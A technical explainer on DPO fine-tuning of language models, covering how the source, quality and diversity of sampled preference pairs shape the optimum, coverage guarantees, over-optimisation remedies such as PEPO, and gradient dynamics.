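# How the Sampling Distribution of Candidate Responses Shapes DPO Training

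## What is DPO, and what is its sampling distribution?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one marked better than the other, and training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in fewer steps. In RLHF, developers first fine-tune a model on good demonstrations, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then train a second network, the reward model, to predict which responses people prefer. Finally, they run a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the language model repeatedly generates responses and the reward model scores them. DPO replaces the separate reward model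 and the reinforcement learning with a loss function that developers can minimise like any classification loss. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), DPO has been influential largely because it needs less compute and is easier to get working.

The two responses in each pair may have been written by a person, another language model, or the model being trained. The distribution they are drawn from is called the sampling distribution, or sampler. The DPO loss can be computed on pairs from any sampler.

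### From comparisons to a loss

For a prompt $x$, a language model gives every possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. Seen this way, the model is a *policy*. DPO also assumes that each response has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good it is, which nobody observes directly. What people observe is comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model links the two:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

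The left side is the probability that a labeller marks $y_1$ better than $y_2$. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is one unit higher wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is two units higher wins about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference in rewards, so adding the same amount to every response's reward for a given prompt doesn't change it.

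RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward, less a charge for moving away from a fixed starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty: a learned reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and a policy trained only to maximize reward can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

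This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy $\pi^*$ is the solution because the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. A smaller $\beta$ shifts the ideal policy further toward responses with higher reward. For example, if the reference policy gives response A 80% and response B 20%, and B's reward is one unit higher, then the ideal policy gives B about 40% with $\beta=1$, about 65% with $\beta=0.5$, and almost 100% with $\beta=0.1$.

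Nobody can use the formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the ideal policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only differences between rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, ask which parameters make the recorded comparisons most probable, and the result is the DPO loss:

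$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\theta$ are the model's parameters, $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution that the prompts and pairs come from. A response's *implicit reward*, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$, is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. Training normally starts with $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so both implicit rewards start at zero and the loss starts at $\log 2$, the loss from giving each response a 50% chance of being preferred. The loss falls as the chosen response's implicit reward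 increases relative to the rejected one's.

### Three distributions in one formula

The DPO loss involves three distributions that are easy to confuse. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the only one that training changes. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the fixed baseline in the denominator of the implicit reward. The sampler appears only implicitly, through the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ in the subscript of the expectation, and determines which responses the loss is computed on.

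In the simplest version of DPO, which Rafailov et al. outline, the reference policy generates both responses to each prompt and people label them, so the sampling distribution is the reference policy. Rafailov et al. acknowledge that in practice one would rather reuse a public dataset, whose responses came from some other model. When that model is unavailable, they create a substitute reference by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. This reduces the mismatch between the reference policy and the model that generated the data, but doesn't remove it.

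Later theoretical work defines the sampler separately from the outset. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) treats $\mathcal{D}$ as an input to the loss, built by drawing a prompt, then two responses, and labelling the responses by the Bradley–Terry rule. The responses need not be independent and may come from people or machines. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) allows a separate sampler for each response in the pair, and either sampler may be fixed or change with the policy. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes the data after labelling, with one distribution for chosen responses and another for rejected ones. These distributions differ even when both candidates come from the same sampler, because labelling puts better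 responses in the chosen set and worse ones in the rejected set.

The formula for $\pi^*$ contains the reference policy, the reward and $\beta$, but no sampler. In theory, then, the source of the preference pairs should not affect the final policy. This assumes that the sampler can produce every response that matters, and that there is enough data and training to reach the optimum.

### Whose responses, and when

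*On-policy* data are responses generated by the model being trained or a very recent copy of it. *Off-policy* data come from people, other models or a much older copy. Most experimental papers classify responses by source in this way. *P²-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that read images, instead counts a response as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability, so a human-written response can qualify.

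DPO variants also differ in when the responses are generated. *Offline* DPO trains on a fixed dataset. In each round of *iterative* DPO, the current model generates new responses, a judge labels them, and ordinary DPO trains the model on the labelled responses. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a common form, in which developers fit a reward model to an existing offline dataset and use it to label each new batch. Generating and labelling responses every round takes a lot of compute. *Online* DPO generates new pairs throughout training.

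In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) use one parameter, $s$, to cover the range from offline to online training. A separate copy of the model writes the responses, and the trainer refreshes that copy every $s$ parameter updates. Training is fully online at $s=1$ and offline if the copy is never refreshed. They also tried values of 5, 10 and 100, which they call semi-online. A larger $s$ lets machines write many responses in parallel while training continues. Some runs keep the reference policy fixed, and others replace it whenever they refresh the copy.

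Offline DPO often trains on another model's responses and online DPO on the current model's own, but neither has to. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses offline DPO to train a research agent on the model's own outputs. It has the SFT model attempt each task several times, pairs the two best attempts with the two worst, and trains on the resulting 21,000 or so pairs without refreshing them. The data are on-policy at the first update and become outdated as the policy changes. Lanchantin and colleagues' offline baseline is of the same kind, so their comparison of offline with online training tests the effect of the responses' age, not of using another model's responses. Pan and colleagues analyse an online setting in which the current model writes only the rejected responses and the chosen ones come from a fixed high-quality set, so half of every pair is off-policy.

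### How one pair is made

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a recipe for online DPO. For a prompt such as "Why is the sky blue?", the current model writes $K$ responses, say four. The responses differ because the model picks each word at random in proportion to its probability. A reward model then scores each one, for instance 2.1, 1.3, 0.4 and −0.6. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one, and the middle two are discarded. One DPO update on this pair changes the model slightly, and the cycle repeats with the updated model.

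A language model or a program can serve as the judge instead of a reward model. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an early online method by Guo and colleagues in which the current model writes just two responses and a second language model, prompted as an annotator, picks one. For math problems, Lanchantin and colleagues used a program that checks the final answer. They paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one and skipped any problem where the model's attempts were all right or all wrong.

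The rule for selecting responses affects the data as much as the model that writes them. The highest-scoring of four candidates comes from the upper end of what the model can write, and with more candidates, the top response tends to lie even higher. Ranking by score also makes the labels deterministic. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a score of −0.6 would still beat one with a score of 2.1 in about 6% of comparisons, but it never wins when the higher score is always chosen.

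### UltraFeedback, the usual off-policy dataset

Much of the off-policy evidence relies on a single dataset, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). Cui, Yuan and colleagues gathered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and assembled a pool of 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 and Bard to Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. For each instruction, they picked four models at random and further varied the models' behaviour by adding a randomly chosen principle, such as a reminder to be honest, to the system prompt. GPT-4 then read the four responses side by side and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

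To turn the scores into pairs, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, took the response with the highest mean score as chosen and one of the other three, at random, as rejected. They didn't always reject the worst response because they wanted variety and a harder task. Their 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr, generated no responses during its DPO training. The paired dataset, with about 61,100 training examples, became a standard resource, and work such as *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still uses it for training.

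Those labels include no human preferences. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) accordingly classes training on UltraFeedback as distillation, the transfer of behaviour from stronger models to a weaker one. How much stronger they are depends on the model being trained. The 17 models date from 2023 or earlier, and a capable 2026 model writes better answers than most of them. The labels also complicate comparisons between off-policy and on-policy data. If GPT-4 labelled the off-policy pairs and a reward model labels the on-policy ones, the two sets differ in their labeller as well as in the source of their responses. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, dealt with this by keeping UltraFeedback's responses and relabelling them with PairRM, the same preference model that labelled their on-policy pairs.

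### The usual yardstick

Most of these experiments report AlpacaEval 2 scores. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo also judges which answer is better. The win rate is the judge's average probability that the tested model's answer is better.

Raw win rates reward long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how badly: the baseline model scored 22.9% against its own standard answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts,

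$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\big(A+C\tanh(\Delta/\mathrm{SD})+D_x\big)$$

where $A$ is the difference in strength between the two models, $\Delta$ the difference in length between their answers, SD the standard deviation of that difference, $C$ the effect of length on the verdict, and $D_x$ an adjustment for the instruction. Setting the middle term to zero gives the *length-controlled win rate*, an estimate of the result if both answers had been equally long. The same two prompts now moved the baseline's score only between 41.9% and 51.6%. Across models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

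The correction adjusts only for length, and the score still depends heavily on the judge. Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO model had a win rate of 83.1% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 62.8% with GPT-4o, while the starting model, before training, had 27.3% and 32.0%. Training gained about 56 points with the first judge and 31 with the second. Online training scored higher than offline with both judges.

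Formatting can also affect verdicts. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), human annotators chose the version with markdown formatting 57% of the time, and four of the five language-model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, though the human figure rests on two people and 30 pairs. Verdicts change between runs too. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two Llama models nearly tied on raw win rate on AlpacaEval's instructions, and a Gemini judge reversed their order in 4 of 10 re-runs. Gaps of a point or two between training recipes therefore deserve little weight.

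Even the benchmark's length correction can interfere with a comparison of training data. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than a rival model's, and suggests that the correction was the likely reason for its low score. Labels that favour long responses teach a model to write them, and the correction then lowers the model's score.

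### What can vary in a sampler

Researchers vary three properties of the sampler. *Origin* is who or what wrote the responses, and how closely that source resembles the model being trained. *Quality* is how good the responses are, which can differ between the chosen and rejected responses in a pair. *Diversity* is how much the candidates for one prompt differ from each other. Sun and colleagues distinguish this from disagreement among the people or models labelling them.

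The three usually change together. When a researcher replaces UltraFeedback's responses with a model's own, the origin changes, but the quality now depends on how good that model is, and four answers from one model will usually resemble each other more than four answers from four models. If the win rate then rises, the researcher does not yet know which change was responsible.

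## Why does the source of the responses matter at all?

DPO has the same optimum for any sampler that can produce every response, provided that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data are unlimited, and the policy can represent any distribution over responses. Real training falls short of these conditions, and wherever it does, the sampler affects the final model.

### One optimum for every sampler

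Take a prompt $x$ and two responses, and let $p$ be the true probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$. The policy implies a probability of its own, $p_\theta=\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2))$. Averaged over many labels, the pair contributes

$$-p\log p_\theta-(1-p)\log(1-p_\theta)$$

to the loss, and this is smallest when $p_\theta=p$. The full DPO loss is a weighted average of such terms, one for each pair, and the sampler determines only the weights. A policy that minimises every term therefore minimises the average under any weights. The ideal policy $\pi^*$ does so: once $Z(x)$ cancels, its implicit rewards differ by exactly the true differences in reward, and $p_\theta=p$ for every pair.

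If the sampler gives every pair of responses some probability, $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. Any other optimal policy $\pi$ would have to match $\pi^*$ on the difference in log-probability between any two responses, so $\log(\pi/\pi^*)$ would be the same number for every response to a prompt. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so that number must be zero, and $\pi=\pi^*$. The sampler doesn't need to produce every pair, because comparing A with B and B with C also determines the difference between A and C. Rafailov and colleagues reach the same result by treating reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt.

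### What the loss leaves open

If the sampler misses some responses, the optimum is no longer unique, because the data determine only the relative probabilities of the sampled responses. Kim and colleagues prove this in a lemma about the sampler's support, the set of responses it can produce. Given any policy that minimises the DPO loss, we can multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the support by a common factor and spread the remaining probability over the other responses in any way. The new policy has the same loss because the common factor cancels whenever the loss compares two sampled responses.

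For example, suppose a reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Let $\beta=1$, let A's reward be $\ln 3$ higher than B's, so that A wins 75% of their comparisons, and let the sampler never produce C. At the optimum, the ratio of A to B must be three times its reference value of 2/3, which makes it 2. Every policy of the form

$$\big(\pi(A),\,\pi(B),\,\pi(C)\big)=\Big(\frac{2q}{3},\;\frac{q}{3},\;1-q\Big),\qquad 0<q<1$$

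satisfies this. With $q=0.9$, the model gives A 60%, B 30% and C 10%. With $q=0.03$, it gives C 97%. Both policies have a loss of about 0.56, and no amount of further data from this sampler would tell them apart. The RLHF objective does tell them apart, because it counts C's reward. If C is exactly as good as B, the ideal policy gives C about 36%. Giving C 97% is right only if C's reward is about 4 units higher than B's.

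The training procedure determines which of these policies the model reaches. If the model stores a separate score for each response, gradient descent raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. Starting from the reference policy, training ends with A at 34%, B at 17% and C at 49%. C keeps almost all of its starting probability even if it is a terrible response, though nothing pushes it towards 97% in this case. Kim and colleagues describe the loss as a plateau over responses like C, which the reference policy produces but the sampler omits.

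Limited data cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the sampler produces C, but only 1% of the time. Among 1,000 pairs, about 20 will compare C with something else. Even if those comparisons are as informative as possible, the estimate of C's reward relative to the others will have a standard error of about 0.45. DPO divides rewards by $\beta$ when it turns them into log-probabilities, so with $\beta=0.1$ an error of that size changes C's relative probability by a factor of almost 90. If C happens to win all 20 comparisons, its best-fitting reward is infinite.

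### Global and local coverage

Theorists measure this weakness by dividing a response's probability under some policy of interest by its probability under the sampler. A ratio of 100 means the policy produces the response 100 times as often as the sampler does. The sampler covers a policy well if this ratio is small for every response.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, used such ratios to compare offline DPO with RLHF. They took the reference policy as the sampler. *Global* coverage requires a single constant that limits the ratio for every possible policy:

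$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\mathrm{glo}}\quad\text{for all }\pi$$

*Local* coverage requires the same only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. Its constant, $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$, is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. The global condition is severe because it must hold even for a policy that always writes the same unlikely response. $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is therefore at least one divided by the probability of the least likely response. Even a 100-token response in which each token had a 50% chance has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, which puts $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ at about $10^{30}$ or more.

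Let $J$ be the RLHF objective. Song and colleagues proved that

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}})=O\big(C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on sampled responses. For DPO, the learned reward is the implicit one.

RLHF needs only the smaller constant because it applies the KL penalty to responses that the current policy generates. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, moving away from the reference policy can gain at most $2R'$ in reward, so any policy with a KL divergence above $2R'/\beta$ scores worse on the RLHF objective than the reference policy does. The trained policy therefore stays within that bound, and only coverage of policies within it matters. DPO computes its loss only on the dataset, so it does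 not directly penalize responses outside the dataset.

A counterexample shows that DPO needs global coverage. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the reference policy gives nonzero probability to only two of them. DPO learns rewards for those two that are each just 0.01 too low. With $\beta=0.1$, their probabilities are then about 10% below the ideal ones, and the missing 10% goes to the third response. The reference policy gives that response zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity. A smaller error would move less probability to the third response, but any nonzero amount makes the divergence infinite.

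The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the reward model's scores are bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if its reward model could give the third response an unlimited score, but they consider that unrealistic because developers normally clip or normalise rewards. Local coverage can also be poor in practice, because its constant is always finite but can grow exponentially with the permitted KL divergence. In their theorem, "online" means RLHF with a reward model, and they left methods that collect preference labels on new responses, such as online DPO, to future work. Such methods also change the sampler during training, and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses how coverage can then improve.

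Experiments with a method called HyPO tested the explanation more directly. HyPO keeps DPO's offline pairs and adds a KL penalty on responses from the current model, which requires no new preference labels. When a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained to summarise Reddit posts, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. The win rate of a model half that size rose by about four points. On AlpacaEval 2, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% with HyPO and 28.4% with DPO, but that gap is too small to be strong evidence on its own. The summarisation results are more convincing because they average three runs and the KL divergence fell at both model sizes. Evidently, a model's own responses can help even when nobody labels them. HyPO still scored below RLHF, so the lack of this penalty probably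 isn't DPO's only disadvantage.

### Unseen responses that gain probability

A few months before HyPO, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. They proved that every ideal PPO solution also minimises the DPO loss, but some policies that minimise the DPO loss are not PPO solutions. In their example, the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 50% each and a third response 0%. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the second response has zero probability, so a policy that gives the first response 10% and the third 90% is optimal. PPO can't produce that policy, because the reference policy gives the third response no probability.

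This example relies on a response that always wins, which under Bradley–Terry means an infinite difference in reward. Song and colleagues designed their counterexample to avoid that assumption. But both arguments show only that a bad policy can achieve a low loss. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, question whether DPO would output the policy that Song and colleagues constructed. The calculation with A, B and C gives some support to their doubt, since gradient descent left C near its starting point.

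Xu and colleagues observed this effect in training, though it was modest. They trained small neural networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, using a dataset that covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model they trained for PPO also overrated some uncovered responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from exploiting the error, and PPO found the best policy.

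They then tried a real dataset, SafeRLHF, whose pairs carry labels for both helpfulness and safety. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and then ran DPO, which produced safe answers only 55.4% of the time. Also fine-tuning the model on SafeRLHF's safe responses before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%. Finally, they had the fine-tuned model write new responses, labelled them with a reward model and repeated the process. The rate was 86.7% after one round and 99.9% after four.

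Xu and colleagues attribute these gains to a closer match between the model's outputs and its training data. The experiment can't isolate that cause because the extra fine-tuning taught safe answers directly and the later rounds changed the labels along with the responses. Removing pairs whose two responses had the same safety label raised the rate to 95.8% without any new responses. On programming problems, DPO performed poorly even with fresh responses and almost perfect labels from test cases. A 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 38.6% of introductory problems after supervised fine-tuning, 34.2% after iterative DPO and 44.4% after PPO, with five attempts at each problem.

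### What shared parameters change

A language model computes the probabilities of all responses from the same parameters, so training on A and B also changes C's probability. Suppose the model's structure forces C's implicit reward to be as far above A's as A's is above B's. With the same reference policy as before, comparisons of A and B alone now determine the whole policy, which gives C 83%, A 11% and B 6%. A's probability has fallen from 20% to 11% even though A won most of its comparisons. This is the right outcome if C really is the best response, but if C is bad, the model has generalised wrongly and the dataset has no comparisons involving C that would reveal the error.

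Song and colleagues simulated both possibilities. In the first simulation, each of 100 responses had 16 numerical features, and its reward was a weighted sum of them. They trained only on comparisons among the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. DPO still raised the best response's probability while the probability of chosen responses fell, so this pattern, called likelihood displacement, can accompany successful learning. In the second simulation, 500 responses had unrelated rewards, and the data covered half of them. The average probability of the unseen responses rose, although the data contained no information about their quality.

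Shared parameters also create a dependence on the sampler that perfect coverage can't remove. Most models have far fewer parameters than possible responses, so in general no setting reproduces every true difference in reward. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then finds the policy minimising

$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p_\theta\big)$$

where $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times the data compare $y$ with $y'$, and the KL divergence measures the mismatch between true and implied winning probabilities. In the ideal case every mismatch can be zero, so the counts make no difference. Once some mismatch is unavoidable, DPO sacrifices accuracy on rarely compared pairs to fit the common ones, and more data in the same proportions won't change the result.

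Their example has a best response with a reward of 3, a middling one with 2 and a poor one with 1, all equally likely under the reference policy. The policy has a single parameter, which raises the middling response's score and lowers the best one's by the same amount. Suppose $\beta=1$ and almost all comparisons are between the middling response and the poor one. The middling response usually wins, so DPO raises its score, and the best response's probability drops from 33% to about 9%. The average reward falls from 2 under the reference policy to 1.85. If the responses, rewards and reference policy stay the same but almost all comparisons are between the best response and the poor one, DPO raises the best response's probability to about 87% and the average reward to 2.75.

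A one-parameter policy is much simpler than a language model, and the paper's analysis applies to large $\beta$, where the policy stays near the reference. The weighting by counts applies more generally, and it suggests that how often a sampler produces a response matters, as well as whether it can produce it at all. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a variant of DPO that adds auxiliary variables to the loss to reduce the mismatch, and report that it outperforms DPO on language models.

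### Distrusting responses with little evidence

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) tries to make offline DPO safe when coverage is imperfect. It addresses over-optimisation, in which the training loss keeps improving while the responses get worse. In the paper's experiments, DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not produce the best model.

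PEPO is deliberately pessimistic about uncertain responses. It splits the preference data into separate parts and trains a small DPO-style adapter, a set of added weights, on each part. The adapters then score each candidate response, and PEPO puts the scores on a common scale and uses the lowest. A response that looks good only because of a few lucky comparisons will probably get a high score from one adapter but not the others, so it ends up with a low probability.

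The benefit shows up in the kind of coverage that the guarantee needs. For a comparison policy $\pi$ and a sampler $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$, the relevant quantity is

$$C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose a sampler produces A 50% of the time, B 49% and C 1%. For a policy that gives A two thirds of the time, B one third and C never, $C_\pi$ is about 1.1. Standard DPO's guarantee depends on the largest $C_\pi$ over all policies, which is 100, for a policy that always gives C. PEPO's guarantee depends only on $C_\pi$ for the target policy, so poor coverage of responses that this policy avoids doesn't weaken it. But pessimism can't help PEPO find a good response that the sampler never produces.

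Earlier pessimistic variants of DPO had similar guarantees, but they required knowledge of the sampler's probabilities or of a policy close to it. Developers who train on UltraFeedback lack this knowledge because some of its responses came from proprietary models such as GPT-4. PEPO doesn't require this knowledge, but its proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, bounded rewards and a finite table of prompts and responses with no shared parameters. Its error bound also grows with the number of possible responses, so it is useless for estimating how much data a real language model needs. Barla and colleagues leave open whether a method can handle both an unknown sampler and a general class of policies.

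PEPO nevertheless worked on real models trained on UltraFeedback. Each trained model was compared with its starting model on AlpacaEval 2's instructions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 76.1% of comparisons after PEPO and about 70% after either of two earlier pessimistic methods, χ²PO and DPO with an added supervised loss. Mistral 7B won 87.2% after PEPO, 82.8% after χ²PO and 72.4% after DPO with the supervised loss. Two or three adapters were enough to prevent the late drop in win rate. Splitting the data further made the 7-billion-parameter models worse because each adapter had less data to learn from. PEPO generates text more slowly than DPO and doesn't produce a single trained model, so it suits only the last stage of training.

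### Predicting preferences and writing good responses

Over-optimisation is possible because a policy can fit preferences well and still write badly. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) separate the two formally in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. They define *contextual preference accuracy* as how often the preferred response's probability, relative to the other response's, is higher under the policy than under the reference. In the example with A, B and C, every policy in the family has tripled the ratio of A to B, so all of them, including the one that answers with C 97% of the time, have 75% accuracy on comparisons of A with B, which is the highest possible.

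If DPO's loss is within $\Delta$ of the lowest that any predictor could reach, this accuracy is within $\sqrt{2\Delta}$ of the best possible, so an excess loss of 0.005 lowers it by at most 10 percentage points. Wills and colleagues bound the excess loss by the sum of three terms, which account for the network's limited capacity, the finite dataset and preferences that violate Bradley–Terry. All of these quantities are averages over pairs from the sampler, so a low loss guarantees nothing about responses that the sampler rarely or never produces. Both responses in a pair can also lose probability while the accuracy improves.

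The theory assumes that both responses in a pair come independently from the same distribution and that no response is certain to win. The common recipe of pairing the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest-scoring one violates both assumptions.

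## How do the sampled responses shape each gradient step?

DPO training lowers the loss in many small steps, and each step follows the gradient on a batch of sampled pairs. For one pair, the step moves the parameters in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\beta\;\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\;\Big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big)$$

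The difference in the large brackets raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ weights each pair by the probability, according to the policy, that the rejected response would win, so pairs that the policy ranks wrongly get more weight.

Both implicit rewards start at zero, so every pair has an initial weight of 1/2. An expert's essay paired with nonsense gets the same weight as two similar answers from the model itself. The source of a pair therefore first affects training through the direction of the step, not the weight. The weights also separate slowly. With $\beta=0.1$, a pair's weight falls to 0.12 only when the chosen response has become about 500 million times more likely relative to the rejected one, though in a 200-token response this takes a change of only about 10% in the probability of each token.

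The direction of each gradient step depends on the individual tokens. At each position, the model computes a score, or logit, for every possible token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If a token has probability $p$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, so a token with 95% probability contributes 0.05 and one with 1% probability contributes 0.99. Low-probability tokens therefore have the most influence on the direction, and responses from sources other than the model contain more of them.

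### Which responses gain probability

A response can be chosen in one pair and rejected in another, so its fate depends on the average over all the pairs that contain it. For two responses $y$ and $y'$, averaging the gradient over many labels replaces the weight with the true probability that $y$ beats $y'$ minus the probability that the policy implies. Kim and colleagues average this difference over the rivals that the sampler pairs with $y$. To first order, one gradient step changes the implicit reward of $y$ in proportion to

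$$p(y)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P_\theta(y\succ y')\big]\Big)$$

where $p(y)$ is how often the sampler produces $y$. A response gains probability if its true win rate against sampled rivals is higher than its implied win rate, and loses probability if it is lower.

At the first step, the implied win rate is 50% for every response, so a response's probability rises if it beats its sampled rivals more than half the time. For example, a response with a reward of 0 wins 73% of comparisons if the sampler draws only rivals with a reward of −1, so its probability rises. If the sampler instead draws only rivals with a reward of +1, the same response wins 27% and its probability falls. With unlimited data and full coverage, both samplers would still lead to the same final policy.

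The theorem, like the earlier example with A, B and C, assumes that training can adjust each response separately, so a response outside the dataset gets no update. It also leaves out the small changes needed to make the probabilities add up to one.

Kim and colleagues tested this on 64 prompts. For each prompt, they took a chosen, a rejected and an unrelated response from GPT-4o, and paraphrased the chosen one by swapping in synonyms and editing the punctuation. After one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely and the unrelated one barely changed, as the theorem predicts. But the paraphrase, which was not in the data, also became more likely. When the researchers took one step on all the pairs together, many chosen responses became less likely. They suggest that the update for each pair also affects similar responses in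 other pairs. The joint step summed the gradients instead of averaging them, so it was also larger than a step on one pair, which may explain part of the result.

### Rejecting what the model rarely writes

Suppose that a step lowers the logit of a rejected response by 1 and leaves all other logits unchanged. If the model gave the response a probability of 0.70, the new probability is

$$\frac{0.70\,e^{-1}}{0.30+0.70\,e^{-1}}\approx 0.46$$

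The other responses share the 0.24 that this frees, and each becomes about 1.8 times as likely. If the rejected response instead started at 0.001, it would fall to about 0.0004, freeing only 0.0006 and making the other responses 0.06% more likely. Repeating the step can never free more than 0.001 in total.

The loss still falls by the same amount in both cases if the starting weights are equal, because the log-ratio between the chosen and rejected responses grows by 1 in each. Rejected responses from other models may contain mistakes that the trained model would almost never make. DPO can then lower its loss by making those mistakes even rarer, while the model's own mistakes remain about as common. A rejected response that the model wrote itself is more likely to contain a mistake worth correcting.

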